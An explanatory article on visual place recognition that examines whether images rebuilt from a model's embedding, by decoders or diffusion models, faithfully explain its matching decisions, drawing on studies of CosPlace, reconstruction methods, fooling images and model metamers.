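# Does an image rebuilt from a place-recognition embedding explain the model's decision? Faithfulness in visual explanations of neural networks

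## How a model recognises a place, and what it would be to explain that

Visual place recognition is the task of working out where a photograph was taken from the picture alone. Robots use it to detect when they have returned to a spot already on their map, and to recover their position indoors, underground or under water, where satellite positioning fails. It is also useful for self-driving cars and augmented-reality devices. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training adjusts gradually. Such a network learns during training to tell one street corner from another, but nobody specifies how it should do so, and the people who train it do not know in advance what method it will learn.

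Several methods try to find out how a network recognises a place, and one of them works backwards from the network's output. A place-recognition network reduces a photograph to a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a second network generates an image from that list. The generated image may look much like the photograph, and the first network may assign both to the same place. Whether the image also shows what the first network relied on depends on exactly what that network computes and on what would count as explaining that computation.

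### From photograph to location

Engineers treat place recognition as a search through photographs whose locations they already know. This formulation has hardly changed since *NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015) described it. *DC-VLAQ* (2026), which proposes a new network for the task, starts from essentially the same one.

To recognise a place, a network $f$ first turns an image $x$ into an embedding, a vector of fixed length $e = f(x)$, which papers in this field often call a descriptor. NetVLAD computes features for a grid of positions across the image, then pools them into one vector without regard to their order. The tutorial *Visual Place Recognition* (2023) gives 128 and 4,096 as example lengths for the vector. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, 96 times as many as an embedding of length 2,048.

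Training makes such a short vector useful by pulling the embeddings of photographs of the same place together and pushing those of different places apart. In a common version, the network processes a query photograph, another photograph of the same place and one of somewhere else. If $d_p$ is the distance between the embeddings of the matching pair and $d_n$ is the distance between those of the mismatched pair, the penalty is $\max(d_p - d_n + m,\ 0)$, which is zero once $d_n$ exceeds $d_p$ by at least a margin $m$. The formula does not specify which visual features, such as façades, skylines or street signs, the network should use.

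The system then recognises a place by measuring distances between embeddings. Engineers compute the database's embeddings in advance, and the system computes the query's embedding when the query arrives. Sferrazza (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Visual Place Recognition through Embedding Space Interpretability*, a master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Turin, gives the two usual measures as the Euclidean distance $\lVert e_i - e_q \rVert$ between a stored embedding $e_i$ and the query's embedding $e_q$, and, for networks that scale every embedding to length 1, $1 - e_i \cdot e_q$. (For vectors of length 1, both measures put the database in the same order, since the squared Euclidean distance is twice the other quantity.) The system sorts the stored photographs by distance and, in the most common arrangement, gives the location of the nearest one as its answer.

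The network outputs a vector, not a location. The answer depends on both that vector and the database, so the same network can give a different answer to the same query if the database changes. Kim, Jung and Kim (2026), in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, used this to test eleven published models. On RobotCar, a collection of repeated drives along the same roads, they matched daytime queries against a night-time database. Then they added daytime photographs of other places, none within 100 metres of the query. After the additions, CosPlace ranked a correct night-time photograph first for 60.7% of queries, down from 91.5%. AnyLoc fell from 95.9% to 20.2%, while MegaLoc barely changed (98.8% to 98.3%). For CosPlace and AnyLoc, closeness between embeddings evidently reflects the light as well as the place, though this was hard to tell from their original scores.

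Those percentages depend on a convention about what counts as correct. A query usually succeeds if at least one of the $K$ nearest photographs lies within 25 metres of where the query's camera stood, and Recall@$K$ is the share of queries that succeed. Masone and Berton (2023), in *Large-scale urban visual geo-localization*, give 25 metres as the accuracy people typically expect in cities. Milford and Fischer (2026), in *Going Places*, a review covering robots, animals and humans, call such a threshold arbitrary and report that some researchers want a match to be close on the map, while others want the two images to show some of the same scene.

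Two photographs taken from the same kerb in opposite directions may show nothing in common. The Eiffel Tower can appear in photographs from two distant parts of Paris, but Arandjelović and colleagues count such a pair as a mismatch because the cameras stood in different places. Explaining why the model matched two photographs therefore means identifying what they share in the embedding, which need not be a landmark or anything a person would use. A successful match also does not determine the camera's exact position and angle. Trivigno (2025), in *Towards Robust Visual Geo-Localization*, distinguishes place recognition, which is accurate to within metres, from visual localization, which is accurate to within centimetres.

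### Two tasks that are easy to confuse with it

Scene classification assigns an image to a kind of place, such as bedroom or ski resort. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write a classifier as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$, where a network $f$ extracts features from the image $x$ and a final stage $g$ turns them into a category $\hat{y}$. Usually $g$ scores each category and picks the one with the highest score. The decision is a label from a fixed list, and "bedroom" is the correct label for any bedroom.

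A place-recognition model must do the opposite and tell apart streets that belong to the same category. Arandjelović and colleagues compared a network they had trained for this task with one that others had trained for scene classification. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how much each network's output changed at every position. The scene classifier's output hardly changed wherever the square was. A building façade with a distinctive piece hidden is still recognisable as a building façade, which was all its task required. The place-recognition network's output changed when the square covered façades or skylines, but changed little when it covered cars or people. An explanation that is right for one network could therefore be quite wrong for the other, even on the same photograph.

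Geolocation by map cell falls between them. Engineers divide the map into cells and train a classifier to pick the cell where a photograph was taken. The decision is again the highest score on a fixed list, but each entry is an area of the map. The system does not search stored photographs, so any information it has about a cell must be in its weights.

Kim and colleagues point out that one line of work trains place-recognition models as classifiers, with photographs of the same place forming a class. CosPlace is one such model. According to Sferrazza, each of its classes groups photographs taken within 10 metres of each other, with the cameras pointing in the same direction to within 30 degrees. After training, however, CosPlace works by search like the others, and its decision is which stored photograph is nearest to the query.

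To explain a place-recognition model's decision, we have to say why one photograph came out nearer to the query than another, rather than why the model chose one label over another, as with a scene classifier that picks "bedroom" over "hotel room". A complete explanation must therefore account for both photographs.

### What a visual explanation can look like

Explanations of image-recognition models take several forms. A heatmap marks each region of the photograph with an estimate of how much it contributed to the decision. A reconstruction is an image that a second model or an optimisation procedure produces from the embedding. A counterfactual image is the photograph altered until the decision changes, with the alteration presented as what mattered. A concept explanation expresses the decision in terms that people have names for, such as "bay window" or "overhead wires", and gives each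 a weight. Some systems give reasons in a sentence or two of text.

Wan and colleagues also sort methods by when the explanation happens. Post-hoc methods analyse a trained model without changing it. Other models have a built-in interpretable stage that the decision must pass through. CosPlace has no such stage, and rebuilding images from its embeddings is a post-hoc method.

### The painted street

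In Sferrazza's thesis, for example, CosPlace turns a photograph of a San Francisco street into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A second model, called a decoder, then generates an image of a street from the embedding. His decoder is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image, using the embedding as a guide. Finally, CosPlace processes the generated image as it would any photograph.

That last step is the round-trip test, which feeds the reconstruction back to the model and checks whether it gives the same embedding or the same decision. Let $D$ be the decoder and $\hat{x} = D(f(x))$ the reconstruction. The strict test requires $f(\hat{x})$ to equal $f(x)$, or in practice to be close to it. The looser test requires only that the search return the same place for $\hat{x}$ as for $x$. Identical embeddings must give identical decisions, because the search receives nothing else from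 the query. If the embeddings are merely close, the decisions may differ.

Sferrazza measured the distance between the embedding of a rebuilt image and the embedding of the original photograph. It averaged 0.79 on photographs from a strip of the city that he had kept out of the decoder's training. Two real photographs from the same CosPlace class were 0.93 apart on average, and two photographs picked at random were 1.40 apart. By this measure, a rebuilt image is on average closer to its original than another photograph of the same place is. This is a strong result and a good reason to expect that the search would often return the right place.

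Let the nearest stored photograph lie at distance $a$ from the query's embedding, and the nearest one from any other place at distance $b$. By the triangle inequality, a reconstruction is certain to keep the decision if its embedding has moved by less than $(b-a)/2$. This guarantee covers a shift of 0.79 only if $b - a$ exceeds 1.58. But a randomly chosen photograph is only about 1.40 away, and the nearest wrong one in a large database will be closer, so $b - a$ will be too small. Sferrazza's averages are distances, so they do not show whether the decision survives, which can only be determined by running the search.

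Even if the search returns the right address for the painted street, three similar claims still need different evidence: that the model recognises the place, that the embedding contains what is needed to recognise it, and that someone has explained why the model decided as it did.

That the model recognises the place is a claim about behaviour. Recall@$K$ measures it over many queries, and no one has to paint anything.

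When the model matches a photograph correctly for reasons other than luck, the embedding must contain enough information to single out the right place in the database being searched, because the search receives only those 2,048 numbers from the query. The decoder helps show what else the embedding may contain. Sferrazza generates several street images from one embedding, each from different noise, and attributes to the embedding whatever stays the same in all of them. This is evidence about the embedding's content. For example, the layout of an intersection might persist across the images while the parked vehicles change.

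Explaining the decision also requires saying which part of the embedding's content made the difference. Arandjelović and colleagues trained a version of their network on query and database photographs captured at the same time, so the same parked cars appeared in every picture of a place. The network learned to rely on the cars. Its Recall@1 on photographs from other times was 38.7%, compared with 33.5% for a network not trained for the task and 68.5% for one trained on images from different dates. On the original photographs, such a network could match a street correctly from an embedding that held all the information it needed, but an explanation that credited the match to the buildings would be wrong.

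Sferrazza's statement of purpose shows how easily the content of an embedding can be confused with the reasons for a model's decision. He wants to understand the information that place-recognition models treat as important "and which is thus preserved" in the embedding. Important information is plausibly preserved, since a network that needs the roofline has to encode it. But treating the rebuilt image as an explanation requires the reverse inference, that preserved information is important, which does not follow. An embedding can retain the shape of a tree that never affects the outcome of a comparison. The image is also rebuilt from the query's embedding alone, without the database, so it cannot show by itself why one stored photograph was chosen over another.

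CosPlace outputs 2,048 numbers with no explanation of them, and a decoder produces the rebuilt image. Wan and colleagues observe that explanations of recognition models typically come from outside the recognition pipeline, as the decoder's does here. Sferrazza trained the decoder as a separate network on 5.35 million street photographs, for more than a week on a single high-end processor. He trained sixteen decoders, one for each version of the place-recognition models he studied. He lists the dependence on a decoder as a limitation, because if the decoder fails to learn how embeddings relate to images, the embeddings can't be interpreted, even if the recognition model works perfectly. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what actually produced the decision, so faithfulness depends on the method that generated the explanation as well as on the model.

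## How an image is rebuilt from an embedding

No formula turns an embedding back into the photograph it came from, because an embedding has so many fewer numbers than an image that a great many images share the same embedding or nearly the same one. Any image that the network maps to a given embedding is called a preimage of that embedding. A reconstruction method produces one preimage, or something close to one, using assumptions about how images usually look, which are called its prior. Researchers have tried three kinds of method, each with a stronger prior than the one before. A stronger prior gives more convincing pictures but makes it harder to tell which parts of a picture came from the embedding.

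### Adjusting pixels until the embedding matches

The first method needs no second network. A program starts from an image of random pixels and computes its embedding. For every pixel, it works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would bring that embedding closer to the target $e$. It shifts all the pixels accordingly and repeats this until the distance stops falling. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. In symbols, the program looks for the image $x$ that minimises

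$$\lVert f(x) - e \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unlike a photograph and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The usual reference for this approach is a 2015 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi.

The penalty is needed because the first term barely constrains the image. An image has 196,608 numbers and its embedding has only 2,048, so there are at least 194,560 independent directions in which a small change to any such image has practically no effect on the embedding. Without a penalty, the program tends to produce something like television static that has the right embedding. A common choice for $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in static and mostly small in photographs. If $\lambda$ is too small, the result is still static, and if it is too large, the result is a smooth blur with the wrong embedding.

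This prior is weak, which helps interpretation. A preference for smoothness carries no information about streets or houses, so any roofline that emerges from the noise must have come from the network under study. The drawbacks are that the program has to run a new search for every image and the pictures are often hard to read.

### Training a decoder

A trained decoder is a second network that rebuilds the image in a single pass, without a search. Researchers compute the embeddings of a large set of photographs and adjust the decoder $D$ to make $D(f(x))$ as close as possible to the original photograph $x$ on average.

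The best possible decoder trained to minimise squared differences between pixels outputs the average of all the photographs that share the embedding. If half of those photographs show a dark van at the kerb and half show an empty kerb, its best output is a grey smear in the shape of a van. Blur can therefore mark a detail that the embedding does not determine, although a poorly trained decoder also produces blur. The decoder learns from its training photographs which things usually appear together, and this knowledge replaces the simple preference for smoothness as the prior.

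Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2021), in *Perception Visualization*, used a decoder to explain the mistakes of an image classifier, ResNet-50. They trained the decoder to rebuild images from the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The training penalty had three parts, the first comparing pixels and the second comparing local structure and contrast. For the third, which they took from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, they fed the rebuilt image back into the network and compared its internal representation with that of the original. They added it because a decoder trained only to match pixels might restore the input photograph even when the classifier had got it wrong.

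The third part is the strict round-trip test, used as a training target. This should make the pictures depend more on the network, but a good round-trip score is then no longer independent evidence, because the decoder was trained to achieve it.

The final explanation combines the rebuilt image $y$ with a heatmap $m$, whose values run from 0 to 1. Each pixel of the explanation is $(1 - m) + m\,y$, so regions the heatmap marks as unimportant turn white and the others show the reconstruction. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a neon sign as a television, and the reconstruction showed a rectangular object like a screen. A heatmap alone would have marked the sign but not shown what the classifier mistook it for. Giulivi and colleagues concluded that the training set probably contained too few neon signs.

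About 100 people took part in a test of the method. Each participant saw 30 photographs with an explanation beside each and had to choose the classifier's prediction from five options, which included both the true label and the predicted one. The classifier had labelled 16 photographs correctly and 14 incorrectly, and participants did not know which. One group saw the method's reconstructions and another saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a standard method. The reconstructions helped people identify the prediction when the classifier had made an error.

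This is useful evidence that the pictures carry information about the classifier's output, but guessing an output is easier than knowing its cause. A decoder that drew a typical television whenever the classifier answered "television" would also help people guess correctly, even if the classifier had based that answer on a patch of wall beside the sign.

### Measuring what the decoder itself loses

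When a detail is missing from a reconstruction, either the network discarded it or the decoder failed to recover it. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) proposed ClaDec, a method for telling these cases apart. They train a decoder on a layer of the classifier, as Giulivi and colleagues do. They also train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder and decoder learn together only to reproduce the image. If both reconstructions lose a detail, the cause may be the architecture or the data. They attribute the loss to the classifier only if the reference reconstruction keeps the detail.

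As a simplified case, suppose that each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that $x_1$ varies far more, and that the code can hold only one number. The reference autoencoder stores $x_1$ because that removes most of the error. A model whose task depends on $x_2$ stores $x_2$. A decoder trained on that model's code recovers $x_2$ well and $x_1$ badly, so its total error is larger, but the pattern of errors shows what the model kept.

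Schneider and Vlachos report results for small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The reconstruction error was 28.6 from the classifier's last layer, which has only ten numbers, compared with 8.48 for the reference. The rebuilt handbags lost their exact shades of grey and looked closer to a standard handbag shape, while the reference kept the greys. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use precise greys. They then trained new classifiers on each set of rebuilt pictures. These reached 89% accuracy with pictures from the original classifier's code and 83% with pictures from the reference, so the code had kept more of the information needed for the task, even though the reference pictures were closer to the originals.

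Four layers earlier, the two errors were almost equal, at 1.93 and 1.87. The classifier still held nearly everything the reference did, including greys that its last layer would discard. A good reconstruction from an intermediate layer can therefore include much that has no effect on the final decision. The same applies to a place-recognition embedding, because the search for the nearest photograph comes after it.

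Schneider and Vlachos also trained the decoder only to produce images that the classifier would label correctly. The pictures became unrecognisable to people, and the reconstruction error was 285.5, compared with 7.49 when the decoder was trained only to match the input. Yet new classifiers did slightly better on the unrecognisable pictures (90.3% against 88.2%). How readable a reconstruction is therefore depends on what the decoder is trained to do, and an image can contain what a classifier needs even if people can't recognise anything in it.

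The reference autoencoder is a valuable control, but the comparison favours it in one respect. Its encoder trains together with its decoder and so learns to store information in a form that the decoder can easily use, which the classifier was not trained to do. Some of the difference between the two reconstructions could therefore come from information that the classifier kept in a form that is harder to decode.

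### Drawing many images with a diffusion model

The methods so far give one image per embedding. A diffusion model instead draws samples from $p(x \mid e)$, the probability distribution over images given the embedding, so it can generate as many possible images as the user wants.

To train a diffusion model, researchers add a random amount of noise to a photograph and have a network predict that noise from the noisy image and the embedding. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the embedding at every step. Different starting noise produces a different image. Most current systems work on a compressed version of the image to save computation. In Sferrazza's models, the compressed version has 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608, and a separate, previously trained network expands it into pixels at the end.

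The distribution can be written as

$$p(x \mid e) \propto p(e \mid x)\, p(x).$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the prior, which the model has learned from its training images. Where the embedding lacks information about part of the image, the prior fills in plausible, sharp detail. In the earlier example, the grey smear becomes a crisp van in some samples and an empty kerb in others, and someone who sees only one sample can't tell that the van is a guess.

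Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, show how much the rebuilt image depends on what the generator receives. They kept the weights of a ready-made image generator fixed and trained an additional network to steer it with an image classifier's internal features. In one version the generator received the classifier's last full grid of features, and in the other only the grid's average, a single vector like a place-recognition embedding. They rebuilt 10,000 photographs, ten from each of 1,000 categories, and checked whether the classifier gave each rebuilt image the same top category as the original. They also had the generator draw each category from its name alone and checked how often the classifier recognised it.

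| Classifier | Rebuilt from full grid | Rebuilt from averaged vector | Drawn from the category's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% | 72% |

For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the two more modern classifiers, the images rebuilt from the full grid closely resembled the originals, including their colours and fine detail. The resemblance is less surprising given how much data such a grid can hold. ResNet50's, for example, contains 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as the 224 by 224 input photograph.

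The low figures for the averaged vector are more informative. These classifiers compute their answer from that average, so it must contain everything needed to determine the category. The generator still lost the top category about four times out of five, so a poor reconstruction is weak evidence that an embedding lacks information.

The last column shows the strength of the prior. When the generator was given only a category's name, ResNet50 recognised the resulting pictures slightly more often than reconstructions from ResNet50's own features. A generator that can already draw toucans needs very little information from the classifier to produce a picture that the classifier will label a toucan. Neukirch and colleagues also found that pictures rebuilt from one classifier's features were recognised nearly as often by another. For pictures rebuilt from SwinV2's features, the top category stayed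 the same in 81% of cases when SwinV2 classified them and in 77% when ResNet50 did. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that most of what makes these pictures recognisable is not specific to the network that supplied the features.

The same generator can show how changing the features changes the generated image. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of ConvNeXt's features to a quarter of its strength, generated images with and without the change from the same starting noise, and marked the pixels that differed. In photographs of indigo buntings, the three components they studied corresponded to the background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. The differences show what a component represents, but measuring its effect on the classification would require a separate test.

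### Rebuilding streets from CosPlace

Two master's students at the Polytechnic University of Turin applied diffusion models to place recognition. The first was Pinna (2024), in *Applications of Generative AI via Latent Diffusion for Explainability in Geolocalization*. He began by training generators on San Francisco street images without embeddings, and they produced plausible city streets from the prior alone. He then trained a generator on photographs of Pittsburgh and their 512-number CosPlace embeddings, and compared the rebuilt images with the originals by eye.

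The rebuilt images usually preserved the position and orientation of buildings relative to the street, but much else changed. A cloudy sky could become clear, a shaded street could become sunny, and one orange building turned red. Cars and pedestrians often disappeared. Windows differed in number and shape, and road signs appeared in the right position but with a different form.

Pinna takes these changes as evidence that CosPlace doesn't use the sky to recognise a place, rarely gets useful information from windows, and is robust to changes in light. Some of this is plausible. Cars move, so they are usually poor cues for a network trained on photographs taken years apart. Pinna also notes an exception that Arandjelović and colleagues had demonstrated, in which a parked car appears in every photograph of a place and becomes a cue. He suggests using reconstructions to find such cases. This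 is sensible, because a car that persists across many rebuilt images would be a specific and checkable warning.

The evidence on windows is weaker. Limited hardware forced Pinna to use a smaller generator, and he acknowledges that the 256 by 256 resolution may have limited its precision on intricate structures such as windows. The missing windows could therefore be due to CosPlace or to the generator. A reference like that of Schneider and Vlachos could help decide between these explanations.

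Pinna's conclusion about light also needs qualification, because his pictures can't establish that CosPlace is insensitive to lighting in general. The day-and-night experiment by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, indicates that CosPlace's embeddings record something about the light. The two findings could both be true if sun and shade affect the embeddings much less than day and night do.

Pinna reports no measurements of how close the rebuilt images' embeddings were to those of the originals. He reports that CosPlace still correctly classified a visibly wrong reconstruction when he fed it back to the model, but this doesn't show how the network reached its decision.

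### Measuring closeness across models

Sferrazza extended the approach to more place-recognition models and measured the results. He kept out of the training a strip of San Francisco about a kilometre deep, with 256,914 photographs, so he could check that the decoders worked on streets they had never processed. Without this check, he could not rule out that a decoder might use the embedding only to identify the location and then reproduce a street memorized in training.

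One setting, called guidance, affects all his results. At each step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the embedding and once without it, and the final prediction is

$$\epsilon_{\text{without}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

With $s = 1$ the generator uses the embedding without exaggerating its influence, and a larger $s$ exaggerates it. For CosPlace embeddings of 2,048 numbers, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 reduced the average distance between the original and rebuilt embeddings from 0.86 to 0.79, but raising it to 10 increased the distance to 0.88. The images looked most like real photographs at $s = 1$, according to a standard statistical comparison in which lower is better. The score was 4.9 at $s = 1$, 11.0 at $s = 2$ and 51.5 at $s = 10$. Sferrazza chose $s = 2$, which gave less natural images but a closer match to the embedding, because his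 aim was to explain embeddings.

He compared the 0.79 with an average of 0.93 for real photographs of the same place. That average comes from all pairs within each of 1,842 CosPlace classes in the held-out strip, all with at least ten photographs. The standard deviation was 0.13, and the values for individual classes ranged from 0.58 to 1.30. The result for the rebuilt images is therefore better than the same-place average by slightly more than one standard deviation.

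They are still far from exact preimages, whose distance would be zero. For embeddings of length 1, a distance can be converted into an angle, and 0.79 corresponds to about 47 degrees. The average same-place pair is at about 55 degrees and the average random pair at about 89, almost a right angle. Sferrazza also checked whether the rebuilt images' embeddings fell within the region that embeddings of real photographs occupy. With 50,000 images, 68% did at $s = 2$. (The figure depends on the sample size, and was 93% with 14,000 images.)

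The same-place comparison covers only CosPlace. For the other models, including the more recent MixVPR and SALAD, Sferrazza compared rebuilt images with random pairs of photographs, which is a much easier standard to beat.

| Model | Numbers in embedding | Random pairs | Rebuilt, $s = 1$ | Rebuilt, $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPlace | 32 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CosPlace | 2,048 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
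| MixVPR | 4,096 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| SALAD | 8,448 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| NetVLAD | 4,096 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| AP-GeM | 2,048 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In every case the rebuilt image was closer to its original than a random photograph would be, so the decoders learned something from each model's embeddings. How much they learned varies, and NetVLAD's rebuilt images are only slightly closer than random pairs. The raw distances are not comparable between models. AP-GeM's distance of 0.89 is lower than MixVPR's 0.94, but AP-GeM also places all photographs closer together.

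The shortest embedding, the CosPlace version with 32 numbers, gives the best match, but its pictures weren't necessarily the most accurate. Sferrazza found that decoders for longer embeddings tended to finish training with lower error, which suggests that longer embeddings give them more useful information. A short embedding puts fewer constraints on an image, so more images match it, including many that look unlike the original. Shortening the embedding can therefore improve the round-trip score while making the rebuilt image less like the original.

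### Cars, night and snow

In his presentation of the thesis, Sferrazza used the decoders to examine whether place-recognition models ignore details such as cars, the time of day and the weather. He took one photograph from Mapillary, a collection of street-level images, and generated several versions from its MixVPR embedding and several from its SALAD embedding, to contrast elements that are always present with transient ones. He then rebuilt a street at night and a snowy scene from SALAD embeddings. He titled the night example "Night is irrelevant" and noted with surprise that even the snow disappeared.

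The cars are the most convincing of these examples. San Francisco's streets are full of cars, so the decoder has learned to draw them and where to place them. If the cars in the original photograph are missing from the reconstructions, or their positions change from one sample to the next, the decoder has not taken those positions from the embedding.

A simpler explanation for the missing snow is that Sferrazza trained the decoder only on photographs of San Francisco, where snow is extremely rare. In the formula above, $p(x)$ is therefore practically zero for every snowy image, and so is the product, whatever the embedding contains. Even if SALAD recorded the snow in detail, this decoder would be very unlikely to generate it. The night-time example has the same weakness if the training photographs were taken almost entirely in daylight, as is usual for large street-level surveys.

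A decoder trained on scenes from every season would be a fairer test. It would take less computation to skip reconstruction and train a simple classifier to tell snowy from snowless scenes using only their SALAD embeddings. If the classifier succeeded on new places, that would show that the embeddings do contain information about snow.

### Separating the embedding from the prior

To separate the two, Sferrazza looks for what stays the same across several images generated from one embedding. His early experiments suggested that seven to nine images are usually enough, and he notes that people find it hard to compare more than that.

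Constancy across samples is useful evidence, but it is not enough on its own. Nearly every street image has a road at the bottom and sky at the top, and a generator trained on streets will produce both even without an embedding. We also need to check whether the embedding changes how likely a feature is. For a feature $A$, such as a tall building on the left, we compare $p(A \mid e)$, its frequency among samples from this embedding, with $p(A)$, its frequency among samples drawn with no embedding or with embeddings of other places. If a tall building stands on the left in nine out of nine samples from this embedding and in one out of ten otherwise, the embedding is clearly responsible. If a grey road surface appears in nine out of nine samples from this embedding and in nineteen out of twenty otherwise, the samples provide almost no evidence that the embedding is responsible. Pinna's images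 from generators without an embedding are the kind of baseline needed here, but the generator would have to be trained on the same photographs.

Using few samples can also make a feature seem more fixed than it is. A feature that the generator includes 80% of the time will appear in all seven samples with probability $0.8^7$, or about 21%. Guidance adds to the problem because a higher $s$ makes samples match the embedding more closely but vary less. Some of the agreement between samples at $s = 2$ may therefore come from the guidance setting, and repeating the comparison at $s = 1$ would show how much.

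Finally, a feature can appear in every sample and still be wrong. If the embedding indicates a district of the city where the decoder has learned to expect bay windows, every sample will show them, even for a house that has none. Comparing the samples with the original photograph reveals this error, but that is impossible for embeddings that belong to no photograph, such as the average of a group, which Sferrazza also turned into pictures. Neukirch and colleagues found that when they mixed the features of two photographs, the rebuilt image usually matched the mixture worst at equal proportions. The generator still produced an image, so they could detect the poor fit only by measuring it.

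When a feature is constant across samples, uncommon without the embedding and correct for photographs from streets outside the training set, the conclusion is strong. The decoder received nothing about the photograph except its embedding, so the embedding must contain information about that feature. Information theory expresses this as an inequality. If $I(A; e)$ measures how much the embedding reveals about a feature $A$ of the photograph, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image, then

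$$I(A; \hat{x}) \le I(A; e).$$

A decoder can lose information about the photograph but can't create any, so a good reconstruction establishes that the information is present in the embedding. The search may still rank the photographs by something else in the embedding. The inequality also explains why missing features are much harder to interpret, since $I(A; \hat{x})$ can be zero while $I(A; e)$ is large, as it must have been for many of the categories that Neukirch and colleagues' generator lost.

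## Why a preserved decision does not show how it was reached

The argument for treating a rebuilt image as an explanation has two premises and a conclusion:

- The decoder received nothing about the photograph except its embedding.
- The model makes the same decision about the rebuilt image as about the photograph.
- Therefore, what the rebuilt image shows is what the model used.

The conclusion does not follow. If we feed the original photograph to the model again, the model produces exactly the same embedding, so no reconstruction can do better on the round-trip test. But the photograph does not explain the decision, because it does not show which things in it mattered.

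The photograph did not come from the embedding, but the same argument applies to an image that did. Suppose an embedding held so much detail, and a decoder recovered it so well, that the rebuilt image matched the photograph pixel for pixel. Both premises would be true, but we would have only the picture we started with. A reconstruction can therefore become more accurate without becoming a better explanation. Schneider and Vlachos came close to such a reconstruction when they rebuilt clothing from an intermediate layer, including greys that the classifier's last layer discarded.

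The argument also depends on the premise that the model used whatever the rebuilt image shows. This premise is false if the image shows something that the decoder added, or something from the embedding that made no difference to the decision. If very different images would have led to the same decision, there is little reason to trust the one that the decoder happened to produce.

### What the decoder adds

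A decoder's prior can supply the recognisable parts of a picture by itself, and a preserved decision does not show which parts those are.

Nor does it show that the picture reflects the particular model we want to explain. ResNet50 kept the original top category for 63% of the pictures that Neukirch and colleagues built from its features, but SwinV2, whose features played no part in making them, kept it for 65%. (SwinV2 is the more modern classifier, which may account for its small lead.)

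### How different two images can be

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define several sets of images that a classifier treats alike. For a photograph $x$, some images produce the same values as $x$ at a chosen layer. A larger set produces the same final scores for every category, and a larger set still merely gets the same top category. Place recognition has a similar nesting, since every image with the same embedding as $x$ also gets the same answer from the search:

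$$\{x' : f(x') = f(x)\} \subseteq \{x' : \text{place}(x') = \text{place}(x)\}.$$

Any image in the smaller set passes the strict round-trip test, and any image in the larger set passes the looser one. How much we learn when a reconstruction passes either test depends on how varied the images in the corresponding set are.

An early experiment showed that images with the same top category can be very strange. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) studied AlexNet, then a well-known classifier, which had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. Their evolutionary program stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. It repeatedly picked a stored image, changed it at random and ran AlexNet on the result. The new image replaced the stored one in any category where it scored higher.

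In one version, the program started from random noise and changed individual pixel values. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.59%, but for 45 categories the program had found images that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. Without being told the category, people would not have recognised it in any of these images. In another version, the program changed a formula that generated the whole image, a method that tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural images. People would still not have named the categories.

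These fooling images share some features with the objects they are classified as. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the program needed to produce only the features that distinguish a category from the others, not everything typical of it. They also erased some copies of the repeated patterns, and in many images AlexNet's confidence dropped a little. So a fooling image can be a clue to what a network relies on, but the best evidence here came from erasing parts of the image and measuring the effect, because the high score alone would not have shown which parts mattered.

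A fooling image shares only a label with real photographs, whereas a decoder aims to match the whole embedding, so a defender of reconstructions could fairly object to the comparison. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this closer match in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make the equivalent for a network, called a model metamer, Feather and colleagues used the pixel-adjusting method described earlier, without the penalty for looking unlike a photograph, to match the network's activity at a chosen stage to its activity for a natural image.

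Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network put it in the same category as the original and if, on three measures, it matched the original far more closely than random pairs of training images matched each other. They then asked 22 people to sort natural images and metamers from five standard networks into 16 categories. People did worse with metamers from later stages, and for the last stages they did little better than chance, which is about 6%. The networks recognised the same metamers as well as they recognised natural images. A test with 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets gave a similar result. For the late stages, the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's mistakes either.

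People could also barely recognise the late-stage metamers of networks trained without category labels. This result is especially relevant to place recognition because the training is similar. These networks learn to give similar embeddings to different crops of one image, and most also learn to push apart the embeddings of different images. Place-recognition training is much the same, but uses photographs of one place instead of crops. The study did not include place-recognition networks, but the similarity in training is a reason to expect that some images with the same embedding as a street photograph look nothing like a street.

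A network can respond almost identically at a late stage to a photograph of a dog and to an image that looks like television static. Someone who saw only the static might conclude that the network relies on fine noise, while someone who saw only a diffusion model's picture might conclude that it relies on ears and fur. Both images preserve the decision, so its preservation doesn't favor either conclusion.

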